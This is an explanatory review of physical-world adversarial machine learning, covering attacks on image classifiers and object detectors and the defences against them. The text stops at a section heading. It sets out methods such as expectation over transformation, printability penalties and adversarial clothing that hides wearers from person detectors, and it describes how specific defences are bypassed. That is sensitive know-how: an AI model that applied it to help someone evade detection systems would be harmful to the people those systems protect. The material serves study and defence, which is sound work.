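# The Arms Race between Attack and Defence in Physical-World Adversarial Machine Learning

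## What are physical adversarial attacks, and why is the research called an arms race?

A physical adversarial attack is an object, pattern or signal that someone places in the world to make a machine-learning system perceive a scene wrongly. It reaches the model through the system's own camera or other sensor, so the attacker does not have to break into the computer. Research on such attacks gathered pace from about 2016, with face recognition and traffic signs as early targets, and later spread to systems that detect pedestrians or guide vehicles. Typically, one team publishes an attack, another publishes a defence, and someone then breaks the defence. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, call this exchange an arms race.

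In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested one such attack, a coloured pattern printed on a white T-shirt. They used a phone camera to film people walking, one in the shirt and the others in ordinary clothes, and ran the video through YOLOv2, a program that finds objects in images. They counted a frame as a success only if YOLOv2 missed the wearer and still found whoever was in ordinary clothes, so frames where the program was failing generally did not count as successes. The attack succeeded in 57% of frames.

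YOLOv2 is a detector, a model that locates objects in an image and outputs a box for each, with a label and a confidence score. A classifier is simpler and gives one label to the whole image, such as "stop sign" or "cup". Xu and colleagues used the detector's confidence scores to compute their pattern. They took 2,003 video frames of people in shirts and, for each point of the pattern, worked out whether a slightly different colour would raise or lower the highest "person" score in the frame. Together, these directions form the gradient. They used it to adjust the colours repeatedly until the scores were as low as they could get them.

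The result is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) add in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the alteration must respect some constraint. Here, the attacker may colour only a patch of the shirt. This is a hiding attack because the shirt keeps the detector from reporting a real person. An appearing attack makes the detector report something that is not there.

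### What the attacker knows

Whether an attack is alarming depends on its threat model, which is the list of assumptions behind it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) sorts these assumptions into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. For example, the wearer of the T-shirt wants to go undetected, knows YOLOv2 completely, and can print on cloth but cannot touch the camera or the background.

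This is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the target. Few real attackers would have that knowledge, but Biggio and Roli defend the assumption as a worst case that shows how far a system's performance can fall. A transfer attack requires less knowledge, because the attacker designs the pattern on a model he has and uses it against one whose workings he does not know. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt patterns mostly failed to transfer. In tests on stored video, patterns designed on one detector fooled another in only 10% to 13% of frames. A pattern designed on both detectors together fooled one in 47% of frames and the other in 53%, but the attacker then has to know both.

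In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Biggio and Roli show why this matters with an example involving malicious PDF files. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tried to get such files past their own detector. When the detector used a nonlinear classifier, their most aggressive attack worked for 0.025% of the files. They thought this was because the nonlinearity was hard to invert. Biggio, Roli and colleagues then evaded nonlinear classifiers with an attack that used the classifiers' gradients, and Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. Their first attack had suited linear classifiers, so its failure against a nonlinear one was very weak evidence of security.

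### Digital and physical attacks

Much of the wider literature on adversarial examples concerns digital attacks, in which the attacker changes the stored data that the model receives. Wei and colleagues define a digital attack as one that alters pixels after the camera has formed the image, and a physical attack as one that acts before that, on the object or in front of the lens. For most outsiders, this difference determines whether an attack is feasible. Altering the pixels requires hacking into the camera system, as *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out, but an attacker can carry out a physical attack by wearing a shirt with an adversarial pattern.

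Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, put the contrast into a formula. In a digital attack the model receives

x + δ, with the size of δ below ε,

where x is the original image, δ is the attacker's change and ε is a small limit. If the limit applies to each pixel and ε is 4 on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255, no colour value may move by more than 4 steps, and a person looking at the picture would hardly notice. In a physical attack the model receives

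x + R(M(δ), c),

where M stands for manufacture, R for the camera's recording of the manufactured thing, and c for the conditions at that moment, such as light, distance, angle and weather. The attacker chooses δ, but the model gets only what the printer and the camera leave of it, and c keeps changing. A change of 4 colour steps would rarely survive this. Physical attacks therefore tend to use bold patterns. One common form is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that covers a limited area. Another is adversarial clothes, whole garments in an optimised pattern, which work from several sides.

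Such patterns may be visible. Wang and colleagues still limit the pattern's appearance, but loosely, so that people may see it as long as it does not look suspicious to them. Biggio and Roli go further and call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be as small as possible. They trace this habit to early research on deep networks, which studied how unstable the networks were and so looked for the smallest change that would make them fail. Someone trying to get past a detector has no reason to stop at the smallest change and will use whatever the situation allows.

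Visible attacks are still difficult, though. When Xu and colleagues inserted the T-shirt pattern into stored video, it succeeded in 74% of frames, while the real shirt succeeded in 57% (64% indoors and 47% outdoors). The shirt worked well up to an angle of about 20 degrees and a distance of about 4 metres. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not resolve the pattern. This variability also makes defences harder to test, since every condition may need its own footage.

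### Two ways of keeping score

Researchers usually measure success in these experiments with one of two numbers. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the attack achieves its aim. Average precision (AP) measures how completely and accurately a detector finds objects. A defender wants a low ASR and a high AP.

Suppose a detector is tested on 100 frames, each with one person in it. If it finds the person in only 20 frames under attack, the attack success rate (ASR) is 80%. If a defence raises that number to 80 frames, the ASR drops to 20%.

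*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) explains how AP is calculated from recall and precision. Recall is the share of real people that the detector has found. Precision is the share of its boxes that really hold a person, where a box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. AP is calculated by sorting all boxes from the most to the least confident, going down the list to find the precision at each level of recall, and taking the mean, with zero for levels that the detector never reaches. If the detector in the example draws no false boxes, AP is 20% under attack and 80% with the defence. ASR and AP then add up to 100%, but a few changes to the same 100 frames are enough to change that sum. The table assumes a product that ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.5.

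| What happens in the 100 frames | People found | ASR | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, no defence, no false boxes | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| Attack with defence, no false boxes | 80 | 20% | 80% |
| The same, plus 80 false boxes, all less confident than the correct ones | 80 | 20% | 80% |
| The same, plus 80 false boxes, all more confident than the correct ones | 80 | 20% | 40% |
| A correct box in every frame, but each with a confidence of 0.4 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

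In the fourth row, half of the 160 boxes are wrong. AP averages the best precision available at each level of recall or beyond it. Here that precision is 50% up to the detector's maximum recall of 80%, so AP halves even though nobody has become harder to find. In the last row, AP is perfect but the product reports no one, because AP depends on the order of the confidence scores and does not depend on the threshold at which a product acts on them. An ASR for a hiding attack does depend on that threshold, but it does not count false boxes.

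Researchers have run into both problems. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) notes that AP can stay unchanged when an attack has worked, and can also collapse because the detector finds false faces on the patch itself, which that attacker did not want. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) adds that a box slightly off the object counts as an error, even though the detector has found the object and the attack endangers nobody. One remedy is to report the kinds of error separately, as *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) does by counting missed objects, detections of nonexistent objects and wrong labels.

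Papers also differ in what they divide by to calculate ASR. Xu and colleagues divide by all test frames. For hiding attacks, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* divides by the number of objects the detector found before the attack. Suppose the undefended detector finds a person in 90 of 100 frames when she wears a plain shirt, and in 20 frames under attack, all of them among those 90. The first method gives an ASR of 80%, and the second gives 70 out of 90, or 78%. The gap is wider when the detector already misses many objects without the attack.

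*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports patches that cut the mean AP of YOLOv9, a much later relative of YOLOv2, to 6.95% on a standard set of photographs. So newer detectors are vulnerable too, at least to patches that an attacker designs on the same model and pastes in digitally. The figure does not measure how many pedestrians a product would miss in the street.

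### Reactive and proactive races

The idea of an arms race is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace research on attacks against learning systems to studies of spam filters in 2004, and they also use spam to show how an arms race develops. Filters looked for words typical of spam, so spammers misspelled those words and added innocent ones. In 2005 spammers began putting their messages in attached images, which text filters could not read. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images and with signatures of known spam images. Spammers then obscured the images with random noise, much as websites distort text to keep out bots, and defenders trained classifiers on the images' visual features.

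Biggio and Roli call this a reactive race. The attacker studies the defence and finds a way round it, the designer studies the new attack and builds a countermeasure, and both learn only from what has already happened. This leaves the designer with no protection against an attack nobody has seen before. In the proactive race they recommend, the designer plays both parts before release, identifying likely threats, simulating the attacks, adding countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeating the process. According to *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), this slows the reactive race without ending it, because the real attacker then has to spend more time, skill and money on each step.

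Reacting to attacks is sometimes good enough, and Biggio and Roli acknowledge that it can even be more convenient and effective than anticipating them. A mail provider can tolerate some image spam while it retrains a filter, but it is riskier for a carmaker to wait until an attack makes its vehicles misread a sign.

### Where the military comparison misleads

The comparison with an arms race is partly right because attackers and defenders each respond to the other's latest methods. A defence that stops every existing attack may fail against the first one designed to defeat it. Attackers also have the advantage of moving second, because a defence has to be finalised before anyone can study it.

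The spam race involved real spammers, but in research on physical attacks most of the moves are papers, and the same people often work on both attack and defence. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University, for example, has co-written both. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), by Hu, Huang and colleagues, presented clothing that hides its wearer from several angles. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, attacked nine defences. Hu also worked on the 2026 defence by Zhang, Chang and colleagues, which followed a few months later. A good part of this literature is what Biggio and Roli call a proactive race, which researchers conduct in public by playing the attacker themselves.

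An attack or defence that succeeds in published research may also make little difference to real-world security. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) drew on a full-access security study of machine-learning products with millions of users. They conclude that cycles of attack and defence had produced real insight into machine learning, but that the resulting defences had not substantially improved security in practice, because deployed systems often violate the assumptions behind them. They also found that much cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. Their criticism is mainly of work on tiny pixel changes, so it applies less directly to the T-shirt. But they propose instead comparing the effort an attack takes with what the attacker stands to gain, and that measure applies fully to the T-shirt.

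There is little evidence that criminals use optimised patterns. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a public list kept by the American organisation MITRE. In one of the paper's categories, the attackers were academics who targeted realistic or even live systems without malice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry and could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion, where outsiders cannot see a deployed model's gradients or easily query it.

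Cameras may be different. Someone who wants to hide from one can print a pattern that researchers have published, without computing anything. The low transfer rates of the T-shirt suggest, however, that the pattern would often fail against an unknown detector. A successful attack could easily go unnoticed, because a detector that misses a person records nothing about him.

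## How did attacks come to survive printing, distance and changing light?

Before 2016, researchers studying how to fool neural networks with tiny changes to an image assumed that the attacker could feed pixels straight into the model. Nobody knew whether such an attack would still work after a printer and a camera had degraded the image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They altered photographs so that Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, would label them wrongly. Then they printed the altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and fed the cropped photos back to Inception.

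*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* compared crude attacks with subtle ones. The fast method changes every colour value by the same amount, ε, in a single step, up or down depending on which raises the model's error. Iterative methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, so they find finer patterns. With ε at 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, Inception's first guess was right for 36% of the stored images after the fast attack and for only 1% after the most aggressive iterative attack. On photographs of the images, the fast attack was more effective. Inception was again right for 36% of the fast images but for 60% of the iterative ones, compared with 71% for photos of unaltered images. Each figure is based on about 100 images.

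Kurakin and colleagues suspected that the iterative patterns depended on subtle relations between pixels, which printing and photography disturb. They also tried using only images on which the attack had already fooled the model with high confidence. For the iterative methods, this selection raised, in every setting, the share of attacks that the camera undid, so success on stored images was a poor predictor of whether an attack would survive printing. The test conditions were also easy, since the phone pointed roughly straight at the page in normal indoor light.

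### The objection about distance

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera views the sign from many distances and angles. In July 2017, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai et al.) argued that this variation would defeat adversarial attacks. The researchers altered 100 photos of stop signs to fool the YOLO detector, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered with an iterative method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect.

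That result is weaker than it looks because YOLO was already missing most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres. Some patterns also worked better from further away. When Lu and colleagues used the fast method to design patterns on a sign classifier, the detection rate fell from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. They thought these patterns were coarser and so easier for the camera to capture at a distance. The results support the narrower claim that each pattern works only within some range of distances.

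They also stuck printed signs onto a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely got the altered signs wrong. In one run it mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames but identified it correctly in all the others, so a majority vote over the frames would be enough to identify the sign. They asked whether anyone could build an adversarial example that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be reduced to "a curiosity with little practical impact".

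However, all the attacks they tested had optimised a pattern for one stored image, not for viewing from several distances. Their failure was therefore only weak evidence that an attacker who designed a pattern for several distances would also fail.

### Averaging over views

OpenAI replied within five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) confirmed part of the objection. Inception v3 labelled his adversarial picture of a cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". He then optimised the picture over many random sizes, and the new version fooled the classifier at all of them. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the optimisation made the picture robust to those too.

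Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called the method expectation over transformation (EOT). For a hiding attack, the attacker looks for the pattern p that minimises

E[s(t(p))], with t drawn at random from T.

Here T is the range of conditions the attacker expects, and t is one random draw from it, for example a sign at 10 metres, slightly turned, in shade and left of centre. t(p) is the picture the camera would take under those conditions, and s is the detector's highest score for the object in that picture. E stands for the average over all draws. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the attacker estimates it. At each step he simulates a batch of random views, averages their gradients and adjusts the pattern accordingly.

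Suppose, for example, that an attacker can choose between two patterns and knows how likely each is to fool the detector at three distances.

| | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Pattern B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

An attacker who optimises for distance 1 alone picks A, but one who averages over all three distances picks B, although B is much worse at distance 1.

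The majority vote works well against A but poorly against B. Suppose the car takes one frame at each distance and the frames are independent. Using the same numbers, A fools the detector in at least two of the three frames 14% of the time, and B does so 62% of the time. Real frames are not independent, but a pattern that works at every distance will still beat the vote far more often than one that works at a single distance.

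The choice also depends on how often each distance occurs. If more than about 59% of the frames come from distance 1 and the rest are split equally, A has the better average. An attacker facing a fixed camera above a doorway might therefore prefer A, while one facing a moving car would prefer B. EOT optimises only for the conditions the attacker includes in T, so there is no guarantee that the attack will work under others.

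Athalye and colleagues tested the method on real objects by 3D-printing a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle by Inception v3 and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. They took 100 photos of each from various viewpoints. Inception labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photos, gave it another wrong label in 16 and got it right in 2. For the baseball, the figures were 59, 31 and 10. Inception had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

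This was strong evidence about angle and light, since the simulated views included every rotation and brightness from half to double. It was weaker evidence about distance, because the camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units. The attack was also on a classifier, Inception, while the July paper was about a detector.

Athalye and colleagues found that the wider the range of conditions an attack has to work in, the more the attacker generally has to change the object. They limited the changes by penalising visible difference from the original, but some of their examples were still noticeably altered.

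### Making the pattern printable

Random views do not solve every problem with printing. An optimiser may choose colours that no printer can produce, or fine detail that the camera cannot resolve. Many attacks therefore add two terms to the objective:

E[s(t(p))] + α·TV(p) + β·NPS(p)

TV is total variation, which measures how much neighbouring points differ:

TV(p) = Σ √((p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²)

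The sum runs over all points of the pattern, and p(i,j) is the colour value at row i and column j. TV is low for a pattern of large, even areas and high for one that looks like static. From a distance, a camera blends neighbouring points into one, so static blurs into a dull average colour while large areas keep their colour.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used the non-printability score (NPS), which they took from an earlier attack on face recognition that used printed eyeglass frames. For each colour in the pattern, the attacker measures the distance to every colour the printer can produce and multiplies these distances together. If the printer can produce the exact colour, one distance is zero and so is the product. The pattern's score is the sum of the products for all its colours. With a printer that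 can produce only black (0) and white (1), mid-grey scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a very light grey scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and white scores 0.

The weights α and β set how much these terms count. High weights give a pattern that prints well but leave the attacker less freedom to lower the detector's score.

Athalye and colleagues' 3D printer produced different colours from one print to the next, so a fixed list of printable colours would not have helped much. They instead treated the colour error as another random condition and averaged over it, along with light and angle.

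Another option is to include the real printer and camera in the optimisation. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes attacks that calculate the model's error from its predictions on photos of the printout. The attacker works out the gradient as though printing and photographing had changed nothing, a shortcut called a straight-through estimator. With changes of 2 to 16 colour steps, accuracy on the photos fell to zero in many cases. The same attacks did poorly on stored images, the reverse of what Kurakin and colleagues had found for iterative methods. So very small changes can survive printing, at least under these conditions. The experiment used only six images and 113 photos, and the classifier received cropped squares, so it does not answer the July objection about distance.

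### From classifiers to detectors

Eykholt and colleagues applied the averaging method to road signs. Besides simulated changes, they used real photographs of signs from different distances and angles, because they thought simulation alone would miss some physical effects. They also limited the attack pattern to a few areas of the sign, so that an attacker could apply it as black and white stickers that passers-by might take for graffiti or street art.

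They tested one sticker design on each of two sign classifiers, from 15 combinations of distance and angle between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). One classifier labelled a real stop sign with these stickers as a speed limit sign in all 15 images, and the other did so in 12. From a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour, the stickers worked in 84.8% and 87.5% of the sampled frames. But the team had cropped every image to the sign by hand. With a rougher, partly random crop, average success in the stationary tests fell to 70% and 60%.

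The next dispute was over the cropping. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the images and videos from the sticker experiment through two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones.

Lu and colleagues argued that a detector is harder to fool because it has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are never exact, so the pattern's position and size within the box vary slightly each time. Cropping the sign neatly by hand removes most of this variation and much of the effect of distance and angle. YOLO also uses parts of the image outside the box. The researchers said that detectors might still be vulnerable, but that nobody had yet shown it.

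Two months later, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) showed this themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed stop signs from an approaching camera and designed a pattern using frames from 12 of the videos. They took Faster R-CNN's highest stop-sign score in each frame and minimised the average across all frames. This is the same idea as EOT, but with real views instead of simulated ones.

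In stored video, Faster R-CNN detected signs altered with the team's three patterns in only 12 of 260 frames, compared with all 260 for the unaltered signs. The team then printed the patterns, stuck them on a real stop sign and drove past it, with an ordinary stop sign nearby for comparison.

| Pattern | Altered sign found | Ordinary sign found |
|---|---|---|
| Large change, no penalty for difference from a normal sign | 121 of 185 frames (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
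| Large change, with that penalty | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Extreme change | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Only the extreme pattern clearly worked. If anything, the comparison understates the attack's effect, because the ordinary sign was smaller than the altered one and should have been harder to find.

Even the extreme pattern's success depended on its surroundings. Faster R-CNN detected a brighter print of it in only 1 of 35 frames in front of trees, but in 22 of 24 frames close up against the sky. A car that misses a sign at a distance but detects it close up may still have time to stop, so the distance at which detection fails matters as much as the number of frames in which it fails.

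Lu and colleagues also found that these patterns resisted simple image cleaning. Shrinking and re-enlarging the image, or smoothing out its fine detail, restored detection of all ten signs that carried a small change made for a single image. For the first of the patterns made for many views, either treatment raised detection on stored video only from 1 to 8 of 110 frames. An attack built to survive distance and blur does not depend on the fine detail that such a defence removes. For a similar reason, Athalye and colleagues could get past defences that randomly transform the input, by including those transformations in T.

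Patterns confined to a small part of the sign still rarely fooled the detector, and covering a whole stop sign is conspicuous. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the sticker method to deal with this. YOLO divides the image into a grid, and as the car approaches, the sign moves between cells that different parts of the network process. The pattern has to work in all of them, so the paper adds random changes of position, size and perspective to the average. The researchers report on Robohub, in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, that YOLO missed the stop sign in almost all frames of a demonstration video. They give no frame count, so the claim is harder to assess than the tables from Lu's team.

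By 2018, attackers could make patterns that worked across many views, and against detectors as well as classifiers, if they accepted visible changes. *ShapeShifter* (2018), an attack on Faster R-CNN, calls its changes overt and says a person would probably notice them but still recognise the stop sign.

When the change is that visible, an attacker may have little reason to bother with optimisation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down takes much less skill, and that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This is a good argument against treating stickers on signs as a pressing danger. It applies less to someone who wants to walk past a camera unnoticed, because he cannot remove himself from the picture.

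### From signs to clothing

Unlike stop signs, which are flat, rigid and always look much the same, people are three-dimensional, flexible and varied in appearance. Each step from attacks on signs to attacks worn as clothing dealt with some of these differences.

The first was to make a pattern that, unlike the turtle's texture, did not depend on the object it was attached to. Athalye and colleagues report that Brown and colleagues used EOT to make an adversarial patch that an attacker can place in any scene to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label. This requires only a small change to the objective, which is to average over many background images as well as over sizes, angles and positions. Averaging over pictures of many different people gives a patch that can hide whoever carries it from a person detector.

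Early patches of this kind were flat boards that people held in front of them. A pattern printed on a shirt wrinkles and stretches as the wearer moves, and rotating or resizing a flat picture does not reproduce that. Xu and colleagues filmed a person wearing a shirt printed with a checkerboard. They used the movement of the squares' corners to calculate how the cloth deformed, and added these deformations to the average. Their adversarial T-shirt had a 57% success rate, compared with 18% for the earlier method they tested.

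The shirt still had one pattern on the chest, so a camera to the side saw only part of it, which helps explain why the shirt worked only from near the front. Hu and colleagues solved this in 2022 with a repeating texture. They optimised it so that any piece cut from it would work on its own and its edges would join up, like wallpaper. A tailor could then cut a T-shirt, skirt or dress from the cloth without lining up the pattern, and a camera would see enough of it from any side.

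Later work dressed computer models of people in the clothes and rendered them with random poses, camera positions and lighting. This extended the method behind the turtle to objects that bend. It lets the attacker optimise the whole garment, including folds and seams, without sewing a new version for every test. The patterns still looked odd, so researchers have tried restricting the search to designs that people already wear, such as camouflage, or to images that score as natural under a generative model. This weakens the attack somewhat, since the most effective pattern rarely looks ordinary. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) suggests that attacks on signs are harder to disguise in this way, because any added pattern stands out on a plain surface.

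Averaging has helped less with transfer to unknown models. An attacker can include several detectors in the average, as Xu and colleagues did with two, but this covers only those detectors. The extreme stop-sign pattern from Lu and colleagues, designed on Faster R-CNN alone, got past that detector in 63% of the drive-by frames and past YOLO in 50%. The gap is modest, but at the closest distance against the sky, each detector found the darker print in 26 of 27 frames. The 2026 patches against YOLOv9 are little evidence of transfer, because the attackers designed them on YOLOv9 itself.

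Changing conditions can even help an attacker. A sticker on a stop sign stays visible to every passing car and inspector. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* describes a technique, Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations, that projects the pattern onto the sign with light instead. The pattern disappears when the attacker stops projecting it, so an inspector who comes later finds an ordinary stop sign.

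## How do defences work, and what does each assume about the attack?

Most defences against physical attacks rely on some trace that an attack leaves, such as sharp edges in the image or unusually strong signals inside the model, so a pattern without that trace can get through. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) points out that no single mechanism deals with every kind of attack.

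Wei and colleagues group defences by where they act. In 16 of the 47 defence papers they count, the defence alters the image before it reaches the model. In 30, it changes the model or its training, and in only one does it check the output. Some of these defences are certified, meaning they come with a proof. The others are empirical, supported by tests against particular attacks.

### Filtering the image

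Many adversarial patches look like coloured static, with large differences between neighbouring points. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, built a filter (LGS) that finds such areas and darkens them. It first measures how sharply the colour changes at each point and rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. Then it divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 points and selects those where the average is above 0.1. In the selected blocks, it replaces each colour value x with

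x · (1 − λg),

where g is the rescaled change at that point and λ is the strength of the filter. The rest of the image stays as it was, and the model receives the result. With λ at 2.3, a point where g is 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, while any point where g is above about 0.43 turns black.

In tests on stored photographs, a patch covering about 4% of the image cut the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3 from 76% to under 1%. The filter restored accuracy to 69%. It also darkened harmless detail, so accuracy on photographs without a patch fell to 71%. A weaker setting, with λ at 1.5, kept 73% on clean photographs but only 56% under attack. These patches were near the edge of the picture, so darkening them rarely affected the object. A patch on someone's chest is harder to handle because it covers part of what the detector has to find.

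LGS assumes that the pattern has sharp changes, so a smooth pattern violates the assumption. Attackers often make their patterns smoother anyway, because the total variation penalty that helps a pattern survive printing also removes sharp changes.

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, look for high entropy instead. Entropy measures how unpredictable the shades in an area are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

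Here pᵢ is the share of points that have shade i. Entropy depends only on how many shades there are and how evenly they occur, so it can differ a lot from sharpness. Take a strip of 16 points:

| Strip | Entropy | Sharp changes |
|---|---|---|
| All the same grey | 0 bits | None |
| Alternating black and white | 1 bit | Everywhere |
| 16 shades in order from black to white | 4 bits | None |
| The same 16 shades in random order | 4 bits | Many |

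LGS would react to the alternating strip and Jedi to the ordered one, while the random strip would set off both.

Jedi slides a window across the image, calculates the entropy at each position and keeps the areas above a threshold. It bases the threshold on the entropy of clean images and adjusts it to the current image, since a street scene is busier than an empty corridor. Jedi then discards scattered spots, which mostly come from natural edges. A small neural network trained on likely patch shapes expands the remaining spots into a full outline. Jedi paints over the outlined area with colours from around it and passes the repaired image to the model.

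Tarchoun and colleagues found that the mean entropy of adversarial patches was at least about 30% higher than that of random crops from ordinary photographs. During optimisation, a patch's entropy rose from the level of a plain image almost to that of random noise. They suspect, but have not proved, that an effective patch needs high entropy because it has to pack a lot of information into a small area.

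A busy background can also weaken the defence. In indoor footage, Jedi raised average precision (AP) under attack from 40% to 88%, close to the 91% without an attack. In outdoor photographs of pedestrians, it raised AP only from 12% to 28%, compared with 53% without an attack. Trees and crowded streets also have high entropy, so a patch stands out less there. An attacker could also use fewer colours to lower a patch's entropy, although Tarchoun and colleagues report that this made their patches much less effective.

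### Learning what patches look like

A defender can train a network on examples of patches instead of choosing a trace by hand. For their defence SAC, described in *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 55,000 images containing adversarial patches, along with a map of where each patch was. For a new image, the network estimates the probability that each point belongs to a patch and marks the points where it exceeds 50%.

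The resulting mask may have holes, so SAC then completes the shape. It assumes that the patch is a square of one of several known sizes, compares the mask with such squares at every position, and blacks out each square that matches closely enough. If the allowed error is 20% and the patch measures 100 by 100 pixels, the first mask can be wrong at up to 2,000 pixels and the blacked-out area will still cover the whole patch. The detector then receives the masked image.

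On stored images with patches of this size, SAC raised the mean AP over all object types from 14% to 45%. The evidence from printed patches is weaker. In 138 photographs, SAC reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 8% to 2%, or from 11 photographs to 3. The patches rarely fooled the detector even without SAC, and Liu and colleagues had trained SAC on photographs of other patches from the same collection.

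NAPGuard also learns from examples, but it is a detector that draws boxes around patches. It was designed particularly to catch naturalistic patches, which resemble ordinary pictures such as a dog or a cartoon. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports that NAPGuard found patches with an AP of 99% on the set of pedestrian photographs used in its training, but only 43% to 58% on four other sets. It often drew its boxes too small or missed the patch, and the paper concludes that it performs poorly on small objects. The defence therefore assumes that a patch will resemble the training examples in size as well as appearance.

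Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine empirical defences on 94 patches designed against 11 detectors. One of them, SAC, raised the AP for people from 34% to 52% against an early type of patch that looks like coloured noise. Against a naturalistic type, SAC left AP at 73% because it found almost none of the patch area, though that patch was a much weaker attack and left less damage to repair. Clothing patterns were a more serious problem. With SAC in place, AP was 34% against the pattern from Xu and colleagues' T-shirt and 4% against another.

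Zheng and colleagues found that naturalistic patches differ from other patches in their overall image statistics, and they think this is why defences trained on the usual patches miss them. Researchers had thought that naturalistic patches escape defences because their fine detail blends into the scene, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between the two kinds.

A patch detector's high accuracy on familiar patches is a poor guide to how well it will detect new ones. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained classifiers to tell whether an image contains a patch. Classifiers using image features from VGG16, an older network, were more accurate on patches seen in training, at close to 100%. Those using features from a vision transformer, a newer type of network, generalised better to unseen patches.

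### Limiting signals inside the model

A neural network turns each region of an image into a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers combine to classify the image. A small adversarial patch has to outweigh the rest of the image, and it often does this by producing extremely large activations. Feature norm clipping, a 2021 method that *PatchBlock* (2026) cites among earlier patch defences, caps their size.

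The cap applies to the norm, or length, of the list: the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A list v longer than the cap c becomes

v · c / ‖v‖,

and shorter lists stay the same. Suppose that an ordinary region produces (3, 4), which has length 5, and a patch produces (30, 40), which has length 50. With a cap of 10, the patch's list shrinks to (6, 8). It still points in the same direction, but it is now only twice as long as the ordinary one instead of ten times.

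Capping activations does not require finding the patch, but it assumes that the attack depends on a few very large activations. An attacker could instead spread the effect over many moderate ones, especially with adversarial clothes, which cover more of the image than a patch. The cap also has to be high enough to let through strong activations from real objects.

Another defence, Zmask, targets these excessive activations. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, it raised the mean AP for people across the 11 detectors from 31% to 57%, while the much simpler LGS reached 72%.

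### Comparing the image with ordinary ones

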